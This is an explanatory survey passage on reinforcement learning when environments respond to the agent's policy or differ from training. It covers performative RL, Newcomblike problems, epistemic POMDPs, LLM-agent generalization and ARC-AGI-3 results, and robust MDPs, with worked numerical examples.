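Many of these examples resemble games. A car manufacturer, for instance, is like the leader in a *Stackelberg game*, where one player commits to a strategy and another then chooses the best response. Game theory assumes that players respond rationally, but the drivers in an NDP can respond in any way. Bell and colleagues doubt that people reason rationally about rare disasters such as car crashes.

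Ratifiability still corresponds to familiar ideas in game theory. In a symmetric game against an opponent that follows the same policy as the agent, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to use it. In the prisoner's dilemma, only defection is ratifiable, although two cooperating copies would each earn more. If the opponent in a zero-sum game sees the agent's policy and plays a best response, only a policy with the best guaranteed result can be ratifiable. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, which is such a game, some value-based agents learn the optimal policy of playing each move with equal probability.

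Research on supervised learning also studies this kind of feedback. For example, a bank's predictions about who will repay a loan can affect who applies. *Performative Prediction*, a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues, describes retraining as a process that tends towards an equilibrium, where the model is the best one for the data it produces. The paper also suggests that reinforcement learning is a special case.

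Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) developed that suggestion in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*. Each policy π induces its own MDP, M(π). A policy is *performatively stable* if it is optimal in the MDP it induces. It is *performatively optimal* if it earns at least as much in the MDP it induces as any other policy earns in the MDP that other policy induces. In an ordinary MDP, a policy is optimal if it takes only the actions with the highest values under that policy. A policy that is ratifiable in every state is therefore also performatively stable.

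Mandal and colleagues show the gap between stable and optimal policies with a one-state example. If the policy takes action a with probability θ, the reward is 1/2 − εθ for action a and 1/2 + εθ for action b. Always taking b is stable and yields a reward of 1/2 per step. Taking a with probability 1/4 raises the reward for b, which increases the average reward to 1/2 + ε/8 per step, or 0.525 when ε = 0.2.

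"Performative Reinforcement Learning" studies a learner that deploys a policy, observes the MDP that results, finds the best policy for that MDP and deploys it in turn. The paper proves that this process converges to a stable policy if the environment responds smoothly and the learner adds a large enough penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions. The policy is then stable for the penalized objective, and the required penalty can be so large that the rewards hardly matter in that objective. With ten states, γ = 0.9 and sensitivities of 0.01 for both rewards and transitions, the penalty's coefficient must exceed about two million, although the total discounted reward is at most 10.

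*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) drops the smoothness assumption by letting the learner choose a policy at random before each episode. Suppose Death goes to Damascus if the traveller's probability of staying is at least 1/2, and to Aleppo otherwise. This response is discontinuous, and no single policy is ratifiable. But the traveller can choose, with equal probability, between a policy of staying with probability 0.5 and one of staying with probability 0.49. Death is then in each city half the time. The traveller earns 4.95 on average, and no fixed policy would earn more than 5 if Death moved in the same way.

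Mandal proved that, however the environment responds, a simple algorithm finds a *locally stable* mixture of policies, with an error that shrinks as 1/√T over T rounds. Local stability compares actions in each state, weighted by how often the deployed policies visit that state. A mixture can therefore be locally stable even when a policy that mostly visits states the deployed ones rarely reach would do better. *Global stability* compares the mixture with all other policies. In one of Mandal's examples, a mixture is exactly locally stable, but every mixture falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount.

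If transition probabilities can vary by at most ε_P between policies, Mandal's algorithm approaches global stability up to an error of order γε_P/(1 − γ)³. Ignoring constants, this is 9 on a scale of 10 when γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01. Mandal also proved that no algorithm that learns from the trajectories of its deployed policies can guarantee an error below order γε_P/(1 − γ), which is 0.09 in the same example. These bounds are far apart, so a much better algorithm may be possible.

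Stability is still the wrong goal in Newcomb's problem, because only two-boxing is stable. The stability gap for any mixture of policies is five times the mixture's average probability of one-boxing.

Similar results hold when several agents learn at once. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas et al., 2025) studies games in which a single function tracks how each player's reward changes when that player changes its policy. It shows that a stable equilibrium exists if the environment is not too sensitive to the players' policies, and that players who each follow their own gradient come close to one.

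### Following the right gradient

Newer algorithms are designed to achieve performative optimality. Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions in whichever direction increases expected reward. In Newcomb's problem, an ordinary policy gradient treats the contents of the box as fixed. Raising p, the probability of one-boxing, then lowers expected reward by 5 per unit, so the agent moves towards two-boxing. But raising p also raises the reward for both actions by 10 per unit. Including this effect changes the slope from −5 to +5, and the agent moves towards one-boxing.

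*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) derives a version of the policy-gradient theorem that includes the environment's response, and describes its algorithm as the first policy-gradient method designed to account for that response. To use such a gradient, the agent has to estimate how its policy affects the rewards and transitions, which it cannot learn by observing a single fixed policy.

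Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, estimated the slope by deploying slightly different policies and comparing their total rewards. They proved that their algorithm approaches a performatively optimal policy in polynomial time, and in their experiments it did so more effectively than existing methods. The proof requires the environment to respond smoothly and every policy to visit each state some minimum share of the time. The algorithm maximizes reward plus a bonus for random behaviour, and the proof also requires this bonus to be large compared with the environment's response. Where the environment responds strongly, the policy the algorithm finds may therefore be more random than the one that earns the most reward.

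### Environments that simulate the agent

An environment could respond to more than the agent's current action probabilities. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues define an *extended environment* as one that can run a copy of the agent on any history, including one that could never occur. The practical form of extended environments includes Newcomblike decision processes (NDPs), which depend only on what the agent would do if its latest observation were different.

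In the "Tempting Button" environment, a button appears on 25% of turns. Pressing it gives a reward of +1, and not pressing it gives −1. On the other turns, the agent's action makes no difference. Instead, the environment runs a copy of the agent to check whether it would have pressed a button had one appeared, and gives −1 if so and +1 if not. An agent that always presses the button averages −0.5 per turn, while one that never does averages +0.5. As in Newcomb's problem, the action that earns more in the moment is part of a policy that earns less overall.

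Alexander and colleagues ran four standard algorithms for 100,000 steps, five times each. Q-learning averaged −0.45, a deep Q-network (DQN) −0.47, and the policy-gradient methods A2C and PPO −0.50 and −0.24 respectively. None averaged above zero, even though ignoring the button is a very simple policy.

They also propose a modification called the *reality check*. Before acting, the agent checks whether it would have taken the actions in its history. If not, it repeats its first action forever. This never changes what the agent does in an ordinary environment, because its real history always passes the check, but it changes what a simulated copy does when given a history the agent could not have produced.

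Alexander and colleagues tested the reality check on a pole-balancing task with an added penalty whenever the agent's choice differed from what a copy would have done if all its past rewards had been zero. In ten runs of 10,000 episodes each, the check significantly improved the scores of both DQN and PPO. They also found an improvement when the copy had half the agent's learning rate. They regard the check as a form of self-reflection, but their own analysis also supports another explanation. The copy may soon meet a history it would not have produced and freeze, so the agent only has to learn which action the copy keeps repeating. The reality check doesn't help with the Tempting Button, where the copy's past actions are real and only the latest observation is changed.

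### Judging whole policies

The most direct remedy is to assign values to policies instead of actions. In Newcomb's problem, an agent could try one-boxing with probabilities 0, 0.5 and 1, each for a while. It would find that these policies earn 5, 7.5 and 10, and choose to one-box every time. *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows that an agent that learns from past success in this way comes to follow that theory, which ranks options by the expected reward given that the agent chooses them. An agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) also one-boxes by scoring a grid of policies, though its designers gave it the rewards and the predictor's accuracy in advance.

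The number of policies grows quickly with the number of states. With ten states and two actions, a Q-table has 20 entries, but there are 1,024 deterministic policies. If the agent also considers random policies, with probabilities in steps of 0.1, there are about 26 billion. A Q-learning agent can use one experience in a state to improve every policy that visits that state. But when the environment responds to the policy, an experience under one policy may not reliably show what would happen under another.

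Each trial also has to last long enough for the environment to respond. A manufacturer that tests careful driving for one day learns how other drivers treat a car they know nothing about. It might have to run a fleet of careful cars for months before other drivers learn what to expect.

Bell and colleagues mention a possible shortcut, training a neural network to predict a policy's reward from a description of the policy. In principle this avoids the errors of action values, but they leave open how practical it is. They expect realistic methods to extend value-based learning so that it detects and corrects its failures, because most real environments depend only partly on the policy.

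### Testing promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) changes the standard for judging a learner. Its agent faces a series of decisions and considers a set of *hypotheses*, each of which recommends an action and promises a reward. The agent also estimates the reward it will get, and these estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must also keep testing that hypothesis. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the total reward from those tests falls further and further below the total promised.

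They construct such an agent with an auction. In each round, the hypotheses bid their promised rewards, up to the limit of their funds. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. Small allowances let every hypothesis eventually bid again, so early bad luck doesn't exclude it forever.

Suppose this agent plays Newcomb's problem against a predictor that foresees its actual choice. A hypothesis that recommends two-boxing and promises 15 loses money, because it receives only 5 each time the agent tests it. A hypothesis that recommends one-boxing and promises 10 always receives 10. The agent can therefore reject this second hypothesis only finitely often, so the agent's own estimate must eventually stay at 10 or above. Since the agent may not overestimate on average, it must earn at least 10 on average, which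 it can do only by one-boxing in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

Bandit researchers usually measure regret against the best action in the same round, with everything else held fixed. Oesterheld and colleagues do not use this comparison. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, this regret is 5p, where p is the probability of one-boxing. It is zero for an agent that always two-boxes and earns 5, and it is 5 for an agent that always one-boxes and earns 10, so minimizing it would minimize the agent's reward. Regret against the best policy, as defined at the start, is lower for the agent that always one-boxes.

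The criterion guarantees good results only in the long run, with no bound on how long that takes, and it covers only the reward in the current round. It also doesn't require the agent to randomize well. In Death in Damascus, Death can keep the agent's reward at zero by predicting every choice. But if the options include tossing a coin that Death can't predict, the agent must learn to earn at least 5 on average.

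When two such agents play a game repeatedly, they can end up in almost any pattern of play in which each earns more than it could guarantee with a fixed action. In the prisoner's dilemma, they may learn to cooperate even though neither takes future rounds into account, while agents that minimize the usual regret learn to defect. But the criterion also allows other outcomes and doesn't determine which one the agents will reach.

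## What has been measured when trained agents meet unfamiliar environments?

Engineers usually train an agent in one set of environments and then use it in another. Suppose an agent has trained on 200 randomly generated mazes. A new maze from the same generator belongs to the class it trained on, although the agent has seen only a small part of that class. A maze whose walls move may fall outside the class. Experimenters have tested both kinds of change, and the results differ a great deal.

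### Hidden state that comes from limited training

Standard methods for MDPs can fail even on maze 201, as Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) showed in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*. In their example, a robot has to find the otters in a zoo. It can read a hand-drawn map or look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time. The robot learns to read every map in its training zoos perfectly, so the best policy there is to use the map. If it misreads one new map in five, using the map in new zoos works only 80% of the time, compared with 95% for looking through the windows. Yet looking through the windows is not the best policy in any single zoo, because every map shows exactly where the otters are.

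Each zoo is a fully observed MDP, since the map is part of the state. But after training, many MDPs still fit everything the robot has seen, and they disagree about what an unfamiliar map means. Ghosh and colleagues treat the identity of the true MDP as a hidden state. In their *epistemic POMDP*, each episode begins with a random draw of an MDP M according to the agent's probabilities given its training data D. M stays fixed until the episode ends, and the agent sees only the state within it. If the agent's prior is right, the expected reward of a policy π in a test episode is

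Σ P(M | D) · V(π, M)

where the sum is over the MDPs that M could be. A Bayes-optimal agent maximizes the same kind of average. In the state aliasing example for Q-learning, the environment itself hid the state. Here the hidden state comes from the agent's ignorance, and more training zoos would reduce it.

Ghosh and colleagues use a guessing task to show how this hurts performance. The agent must name the piece of clothing in a picture. A wrong guess earns a reward of −1, and the agent then guesses again for the same picture. Suppose that after training, the agent assigns probabilities of 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01 to the four possible labels of a new picture.

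An algorithm that assumes an MDP learns to guess the most likely label for a picture. A wrong guess leaves the picture, and therefore the state, unchanged, so the agent repeats the guess. If the four possible labels have probabilities 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, the agent never labels 19% of such pictures correctly. An agent with memory can rule out each label that fails and try the next most likely one, so it makes only 0.09 × 1 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.01 × 3 = 0.30 wrong guesses on average.

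An agent without memory has to guess at random. If label i is correct with probability pᵢ and the agent guesses it with probability qᵢ, the average number of wrong guesses is

Σ pᵢ/qᵢ − 1

The average number of wrong guesses is smallest when each qᵢ is proportional to √pᵢ. In the example, the agent should guess the four labels with probabilities of about 56%, 19%, 19% and 6%, which gives an average of 1.56 wrong guesses. Guessing each label with its own probability pᵢ gives an average of 3, the same as guessing all four equally often.

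These policies all do equally well on the training pictures, where the agent knows every label, so training does not favor the ones that cope with mistakes. When Ghosh and colleagues trained a deep Q-network on this task, it repeated its wrong guesses. It did worse on new pictures than either a version that guessed at random after its first mistake or one that worked by elimination.

Ghosh and colleagues proved that an agent that adds the same amount of randomness everywhere can perform arbitrarily worse than the best policy, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent is. For example, it should go straight for the exit in a maze like those it trained on, and wander only in an unfamiliar one.

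The paper's own method, LEEP, trains four policies, each on a different random resample of the training levels, and penalizes differences between them. The final policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four gives it, with the probabilities rescaled to sum to one. It therefore acts more randomly where the four differ. The paper compares LEEP with a PPO agent that already had a general bonus for randomness, using four video games with 200 training levels each. Averaged over five runs, LEEP scored higher on new levels in three games and about the same in the fourth. With only 50 training levels in the maze game, further training made PPO worse on new mazes, until it scored below the untrained policy it had started from, while LEEP avoided this decline.

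### Training without the noise

Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, found many cases where an agent does better in a noisy environment if it is trained without the noise. They rebuilt simple versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout and made 60 MDPs from them. In some, they added a small random number to the probability of every transition, including transitions that the original game does not allow, and then rescaled the probabilities. By a rough calculation, this shifts about 4% of the probability at each step in their low-noise setting and 20% in their high-noise setting. They drew new random numbers before every game.

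One group of agents trained in the original game and another in the noisy version, and both then played the noisy version. The agents used Q-learning or SARSA, a variant whose target uses the action the agent takes next instead of the best one. Each agent trained for 1,000 games, and the results are averages over 500 agents. The agents that trained without noise scored higher in several Pac-Man layouts and in Pong and Breakout.

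The effect also appeared when the change was meaningful. Agents trained against randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against teleporting ghosts.

There were exceptions, such as one Pac-Man layout where the agents with noisy training did better. In that layout, the two groups had explored largely different combinations of state and action. The size of this difference in exploration correlated with the gap in reward at 0.43 across all the Pac-Man variants and at 0.26 in Pong, so exploration explains only part of the effect.

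By definition, the best policy for the noisy game earns at least as much there as a policy learned elsewhere, so the result reflects what these algorithms learn in 1,000 games. The noise changed before every game, so an agent that trained with it was averaging over a thousand slightly different MDPs, which may have made its estimates less accurate. Bono and colleagues suggest that robots might also benefit from practising in simplified settings, but they tested only games. A later section covers the opposite approach, training against the worst of many simulators.

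### Language-model agents in new surroundings

Companies now use reinforcement learning to train language models as agents that shop, search and write code. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained small open models in one of five text environments and tested them in all five. The table gives the results for the larger model, with seven billion parameters. Scores are out of 100, averaged over eight attempts at each task.

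| Training environment | Score there before and after | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 28.6 → 86.5 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (questions with a search engine) | 31.2 → 46.1 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (crafting items in a game) | 33.6 → 80.9 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 26.6 → 92.0 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | 67.0 → 88.8 | −3.2 |

Training raised scores by an average of 41 points in the environment where it took place and 3.4 points in other environments. Training only on the easier WebShop tasks raised the model's score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5, so task difficulty does not explain the weak transfer between environments.

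The averages for the other environments combine large gains and large losses. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, while training on BabyAI lowered it to 10.3. The drop may be partly because BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step and WebShop does not. Xi and colleagues report that transfer depends on how much the environments differ in what the agent needs to know, what it sees and how it acts. Training in several environments, one after another or mixed together, gave better results overall and caused little forgetting.

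In a finer-grained study, *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) changed one feature of an environment at a time. They trained a model of the same size to answer questions about places and to do calculations with software tools. One version learned by imitating example solutions and another by reinforcement learning, with 6,050 training tasks. Both became nearly perfect when the environment stayed the same.

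Lv and colleagues then gave the tools meaningless names, or kept a familiar name but wrote in the description that the agent must not use the tool. They changed a tool that multiplied by 0.5 so that it multiplied by 0.1, reversed the order in which the agent had to call two tools, and made some tools return nothing. In many of these tests, the agent could have read the new rule in the tool's description, so it did not need to explore.

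Both versions got worse. The version trained by imitation tended to rely on familiar names and sequences of steps. The one trained by reinforcement learning relied more on what the descriptions meant, but it was bad at recognizing when a task had become impossible. Lv and colleagues attribute this to its reward, which depended on the answer and its format. For the version trained by imitation, they suggest adding faults and altered names to the training examples, which would widen the class of environments it trains on.

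Both studies used models from the Qwen2.5 family, which dates from 2024 and is far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Their comparisons show how narrow training affects a small model, but they are a poor guide to how well the strongest models handle unfamiliar environments, because that ability has changed very quickly.

### Games without instructions

The clearest record of the change comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. There are 25 public games and two private sets of 55 games each, which the designers deliberately made unlike the public ones.

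Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. They also required that random play solve a level at most once in 10,000 attempts. The score for a level is the square of the ratio of human actions to agent actions, with a cap slightly above the human level. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human benchmark gets 25% for that level.

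In March 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, the highest of four leading models, and the others scored between 0.1% and 0.4%. Part of the difficulty came from the format. When *DiG-bench* (2026) converted five of the public games to text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level, taking a median of 24 steps per level, compared with 23 for people. However, the conversion changed some puzzles because their logic was spatial.

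Memory made a large difference too. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action, according to the news site The Decoder. OpenAI reported that its scores tripled when it kept the reasoning and summarized older material instead of cutting it off (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

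By September the successor model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached 62.7% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% on an adapted setup that keeps its reasoning between moves. At its maximum effort setting, it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The adapted setup helped most when the model's reasoning effort was set low, raising its score from 17.5% to 98.0%. The standard setup also lets a model carry notes forward, so this is a comparison between two kinds of memory.

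*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one. It also reports a score of 81.2% on the standard setup for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The best standard score had risen from under 1% to over 80% in eight months.

The strongest systems learn a game's rules while playing it, without changing the underlying model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on a compressed open model that ran on a single graphics card. The entry tests guesses about the rules with short bursts of actions and writes the confirmed rules, the rejected ones and useful scripts to files. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. The form of the notes also affects performance. In *Schema* (2026), models wrote the rules of each public game as a program, which raised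 scores by 34 to 41 points over ordinary coding setups that already allowed notes and code. On one game level, an agent with a program needed 279 actions, compared with 1,219 for an agent with notes in prose.

As the epistemic POMDP requires, these agents start out unsure which environment they are in and use the history of the episode to find out. A policy that sees only the current frame cannot do this.

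### How far a perfect score reaches

A score on ARC-AGI-3 is an average over a sample of games, whereas the guarantees in earlier sections cover every environment in a class. If a model completes all 55 games in a private set, and we treat these as random draws from the games that the same designers might produce, we can be 95% confident that it would fail on no more than about 5% of further games. The model could still fail on some games, and the estimate applies only to games from the same source.

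The scores are also consistent with the lower bounds on learning. A hidden-path game with twenty choices would pass the designers' check against luck, since a random player would find the path only about once in a million attempts. But it would fail their other check, because human testers could not find the path either. Any game that people can work out in a few minutes has patterns, and the high scores show that models have become very good at discovering them.

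The games also avoid most of the difficulties that cause guarantees to fail. *Memento 3* (2026) models each level as a deterministic POMDP, in which the same action in the same hidden state always has the same result. Nothing moves while the agent is thinking, and the agent can use an action to restart a level. The environment therefore does not drift or trap the agent permanently, and its rules do not depend on how the agent tends to behave. ARC Prize says that the benchmark does not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

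It is also hard to know how unfamiliar the games are to a given model. The private games differ from the public ones, but a company could generate and train on huge numbers of similar games. The foundation suspects that something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, either by accident or on purpose. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 on them, the model used the correct number-to-colour code in its reasoning, although the code was not in the prompt. A high score could come from an ability to learn new rules, from a training set that already covered most of the possible rules, or both. The difference would matter most in an environment unlike any of the games.

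Everyday work is one such environment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what its user wants, and that most feedback on it has been negative. This is a reviewer's impression rather than a controlled test. A plausible reason for the contrast is that an ARC-AGI-3 level ends when the agent wins, so the agent finds out whether it has understood the goal, while a user's request seldom comes with such a signal.

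## Can an agent plan against a set of possible MDPs?

An engineer who expects the real environment to differ from the training environment can plan for the difference in advance. In a *robust MDP*, the agent knows the states, actions and rewards, but knows only that the transition probabilities lie in some set 𝒫, called the *uncertainty set*. We judge each policy by its value in the worst MDP in the set, and look for the policy whose worst case is best:

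max over π, min over P in 𝒫, of V(π, P)

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues) describes this as a game against an imaginary opponent called *nature*. The agent chooses a policy, and nature then picks the transition probabilities in 𝒫 that give that policy the lowest value.

### One step of robust value iteration

In many robust MDPs, the best worst-case values satisfy the *robust Bellman equation*:

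V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ · min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · V(s′)]

Here 𝒫(s, a) is the set of allowed distributions over next states after action a in state s. The ordinary Bellman equation uses a single known distribution instead of minimizing over this set. *Robust value iteration* starts from any guess at the values and repeatedly replaces each value with the right-hand side of the robust equation.

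Suppose a robot can take a shortcut or a detour, with γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward for either. The shortcut has three possible outcomes.

| Next state | Current value | Allowed probability | Nature's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditch | 0 | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Corridor | 6 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Goal | 10 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.5 |

To find nature's choice, we first give each next state its lowest allowed probability. These add up to 0.65, and we assign the remaining 0.35 starting with the worst state. The ditch gets 0.15, which brings it to its limit, and the corridor gets the other 0.2. The shortcut is then worth 0.9 × (0.3 × 6 + 0.5 × 10) = 6.12. The detour always leads to a state worth 7, so it is worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. The robot takes the detour, and the new value of its current state is 6.3.

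A robot that planned with a single estimate of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for the three probabilities would value the shortcut at 7.38 and take it.

As in an ordinary MDP, each sweep through the states multiplies the largest error in the values by at most γ, so the values converge.

### Why nature chooses separately at each state

The robust Bellman equation takes the worst-case distribution for each state and action independently. This is valid only if 𝒫 contains every combination of the distributions allowed for each state and action. Theorists call this property *rectangularity*, because a rectangle contains every combination of its allowed x and y coordinates.

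Grand-Clément's lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), which share the survey's title, explain why rectangularity makes planning tractable. Once the agent's policy is fixed, nature's problem is an ordinary MDP. Its actions are the allowed distributions at each state, and its rewards are the agent's with the sign reversed. The worst choice at one state never rules out the worst choice at another, so dynamic programming finds them all.

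Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. In the proof that Grand-Clément presents, only one state pays a reward, so in the worst case the agent returns there as rarely as possible. The probabilities of moving into each state must add up to one, just like the probabilities of moving out, and this constraint links the states. With S states, the rarest possible return is once every S steps. This is possible only if the allowed moves include a tour that visits every state exactly once, and deciding whether such a tour exists is a classic NP-hard problem. According to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026), even approximating the worst case is NP-hard.

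### What rectangularity costs

Suppose an agent can accept a gamble that lasts two steps. The first step gives a reward of 1 with probability θ, and the second gives a reward of 1 with probability 1 − θ. The agent knows only that θ lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The expected total reward is θ + (1 − θ) = 1, whatever θ is.

A rectangular set drops the constraint that both steps share the same θ. Nature can then use θ = 0.3 at the first step and θ = 0.7 at the second, which gives a worst case of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. If the agent could instead take a guaranteed reward of 0.8, a robust planner would take it and get 0.2 less each time than it would have by declining. The 0.6 is still a valid lower bound, because the rectangular set contains every MDP in the original set and so its worst case can't be higher.

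A weaker form of rectangularity removes some of this pessimism. It lets nature choose separately at each state, but requires one choice to cover all the actions there. In an example from Suilen and colleagues, an agent chooses once between action a, which pays 50 with probability x and 100 otherwise, and action b, which pays 100 with probability x and 50 otherwise. The value of x lies between 0.1 and 0.9. If nature can choose x after seeing the action, it can limit the agent to an average of 55. If nature must choose x beforehand, the agent can toss a coin and average 75 for any x. Another variant, r-rectangularity, builds the transition probabilities from a small number of shared factors and lets nature choose each factor separately. Neither of these weaker forms includes the other, and neither covers the shared θ.

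### A learner can be robust without a Bellman equation

The robust Bellman equation produces a policy that depends only on the current state, so the agent never uses its experience to work out which MDP it is in. An example adapted from Grand-Clément shows what this can cost. Take the two doors again, but suppose heaven pays 1 for one step, hell pays 0, and both rooms then lead back to the doors. With γ = 0.9, the best guarantee depends on what nature may do:

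- If nature chooses separately for each door, it puts hell behind both, and the guarantee is 0.
- If it must put heaven behind one door but can swap the rooms between visits, the agent should toss a coin each time, which is worth 2.37.
- If it must choose once and for all, the agent should toss a coin on the first visit and use the right door from then on, which is worth 4.29.

Wang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, classified the cases where the robust Bellman equation fails. They found that failure is closely tied to whether the agent can learn something about nature's choice, as it can in the third case.

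*Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, February 2026) uses this idea to prove a general result about long-run average reward. If a policy has sublinear expected regret in every MDP in a set, then no policy has a better worst-case average reward over that set, even if the set is not rectangular. This is because each MDP has a best attainable average reward, and no policy can guarantee more than the lowest of these. A policy with sublinear regret in every MDP attains the best average in each, so it guarantees that lowest value.

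The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the environment is a single MDP from the set, fixed for the whole run. It also assumes that a policy with sublinear regret exists. Wang and Si show that such a policy exists if every MDP in the set is weakly communicating, which excludes traps. Without this condition it may not exist, and their counterexample is essentially the original two-door problem.

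The learner doesn't need to know the set of possible MDPs. If the gamble with θ is offered repeatedly, the learner tries it, finds that its reward averages 1 per round, and keeps accepting it, while the rectangular planner continues to take 0.8.

But the theorem concerns only the long run. A learner has to keep exploring, so when nature has picked the worst MDP, its total reward falls further behind what the guaranteed average would give, typically by order √T. Wang and Si therefore designed a second policy, which begins by acting optimally for the worst MDP in the set while statistically testing whether the observed transitions fit that MDP. If they don't, nature has picked an MDP where the agent can earn more, and the agent switches to the learner until the current epoch ends.

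Each epoch is twice as long as the last, and the test becomes stricter. If the probability of a false alarm falls by a factor of four with each epoch, the expected losses from false alarms total at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. The agent's shortfall then stays below a constant however long it runs. This requires the set to have a single worst MDP that the agent knows at the start and that the test can distinguish from the others.

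### Where the set comes from

The set of possible MDPs can come from data. A robust planner can use the same margins of error as UCRL2, but plan for the least favourable MDP within them instead of the most favourable one. Grand-Clément notes that if the set has a 95% chance of containing the true MDP, the robust policy has at least a 95% chance of earning no less than its calculated worst case.

Using a separate margin of error for each estimate makes the set rectangular but pessimistic. To be 95% sure that the margins hold for all 40 state-action pairs of a small MDP, an engineer might require each one to hold with probability 99.875%. The worst case then puts all 40 estimates at the edge of their margins. A joint confidence region excludes this case by limiting the total error, so a larger error in one estimate reduces the errors allowed in the others. Wang and Si point out that this dependence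 makes the region non-rectangular.

The other common source of such a set is a simulator. The engineer allows every distribution within some distance ρ of the simulator's transition probabilities, measured, for example, in total variation. Choosing ρ means judging how far the simulator is from reality. Running the simulator for longer gives a better estimate of its transition probabilities but no information about ρ.

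### Learning only by interaction

*Distributionally robust reinforcement learning* studies how an agent can learn a robust policy from samples of the environment at the centre of the ball. This is fairly easy if the agent can query the simulator about any state. Lu, Zhong and colleagues proved in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) that, in general, an agent cannot learn efficiently if it must start each episode from the beginning and can reach only the states its actions lead to.

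Their example has a good state that gives a reward of 1 and a bad state that gives 0. In training, the agent starts in the good state and never leaves it. In the worst case, it ends up in the bad state with probability ρ. One of two actions there is more likely to lead back to the good state, but the agent has never been in the bad state and can only guess which one. Suppose ρ = 0.1, the two actions lead back with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 in training, and an episode lasts three steps. A wrong guess lowers the expected reward by 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 per episode. As with the two doors, however long a method trains, its average loss is at least 0.04 in one of the two versions of the problem. The problem remains if the agent can reach the bad state in training, but only with a tiny probability such as 2^(−H), where H is the length of an episode.

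Lu and colleagues call this *support shift*. According to *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025), support shift also rules out sublinear regret when several agents learn together.

The difficulty disappears if the worst-case value of some state is zero, for example because a robot that ends up there is broken for good. Nature then does the most damage by sending the agent to that state, where there is nothing to learn because nothing the agent does there earns a reward. Under this assumption, Lu and colleagues' algorithm finds a policy whose worst case is within ε of the best possible after about

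min{H, 1/ρ} · H²SA/ε²

episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms. With 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps per episode and ε = 1, this is 3.2 million episodes for an ordinary MDP, where ρ = 0, and 1.6 million for ρ = 0.1. A robust policy takes fewer episodes to learn because an agent that faces a 10% risk of ruin at every step gains little by planning more than about ten steps ahead.

### Simulating the worst case

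These algorithms keep a separate estimate for every state, which is impossible for a walking robot. *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (Wang, Gadot and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called EWoK, short for "estimating the worst kernel", that changes the simulator instead of the learning algorithm. A kernel is a table of transition probabilities.

After each action, EWoK samples several possible next states from the simulator and picks one with probability proportional to exp(−v/κ), where v is the agent's current estimate of the state's value. With κ = 0.2 and two candidates valued at 1 and 0.8, it picks the worse one 73% of the time. A smaller κ makes low-value states more likely. The exponential form comes from a theorem that, when the uncertainty set is a ball measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the worst distribution is the simulator's own distribution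 reweighted in this way.

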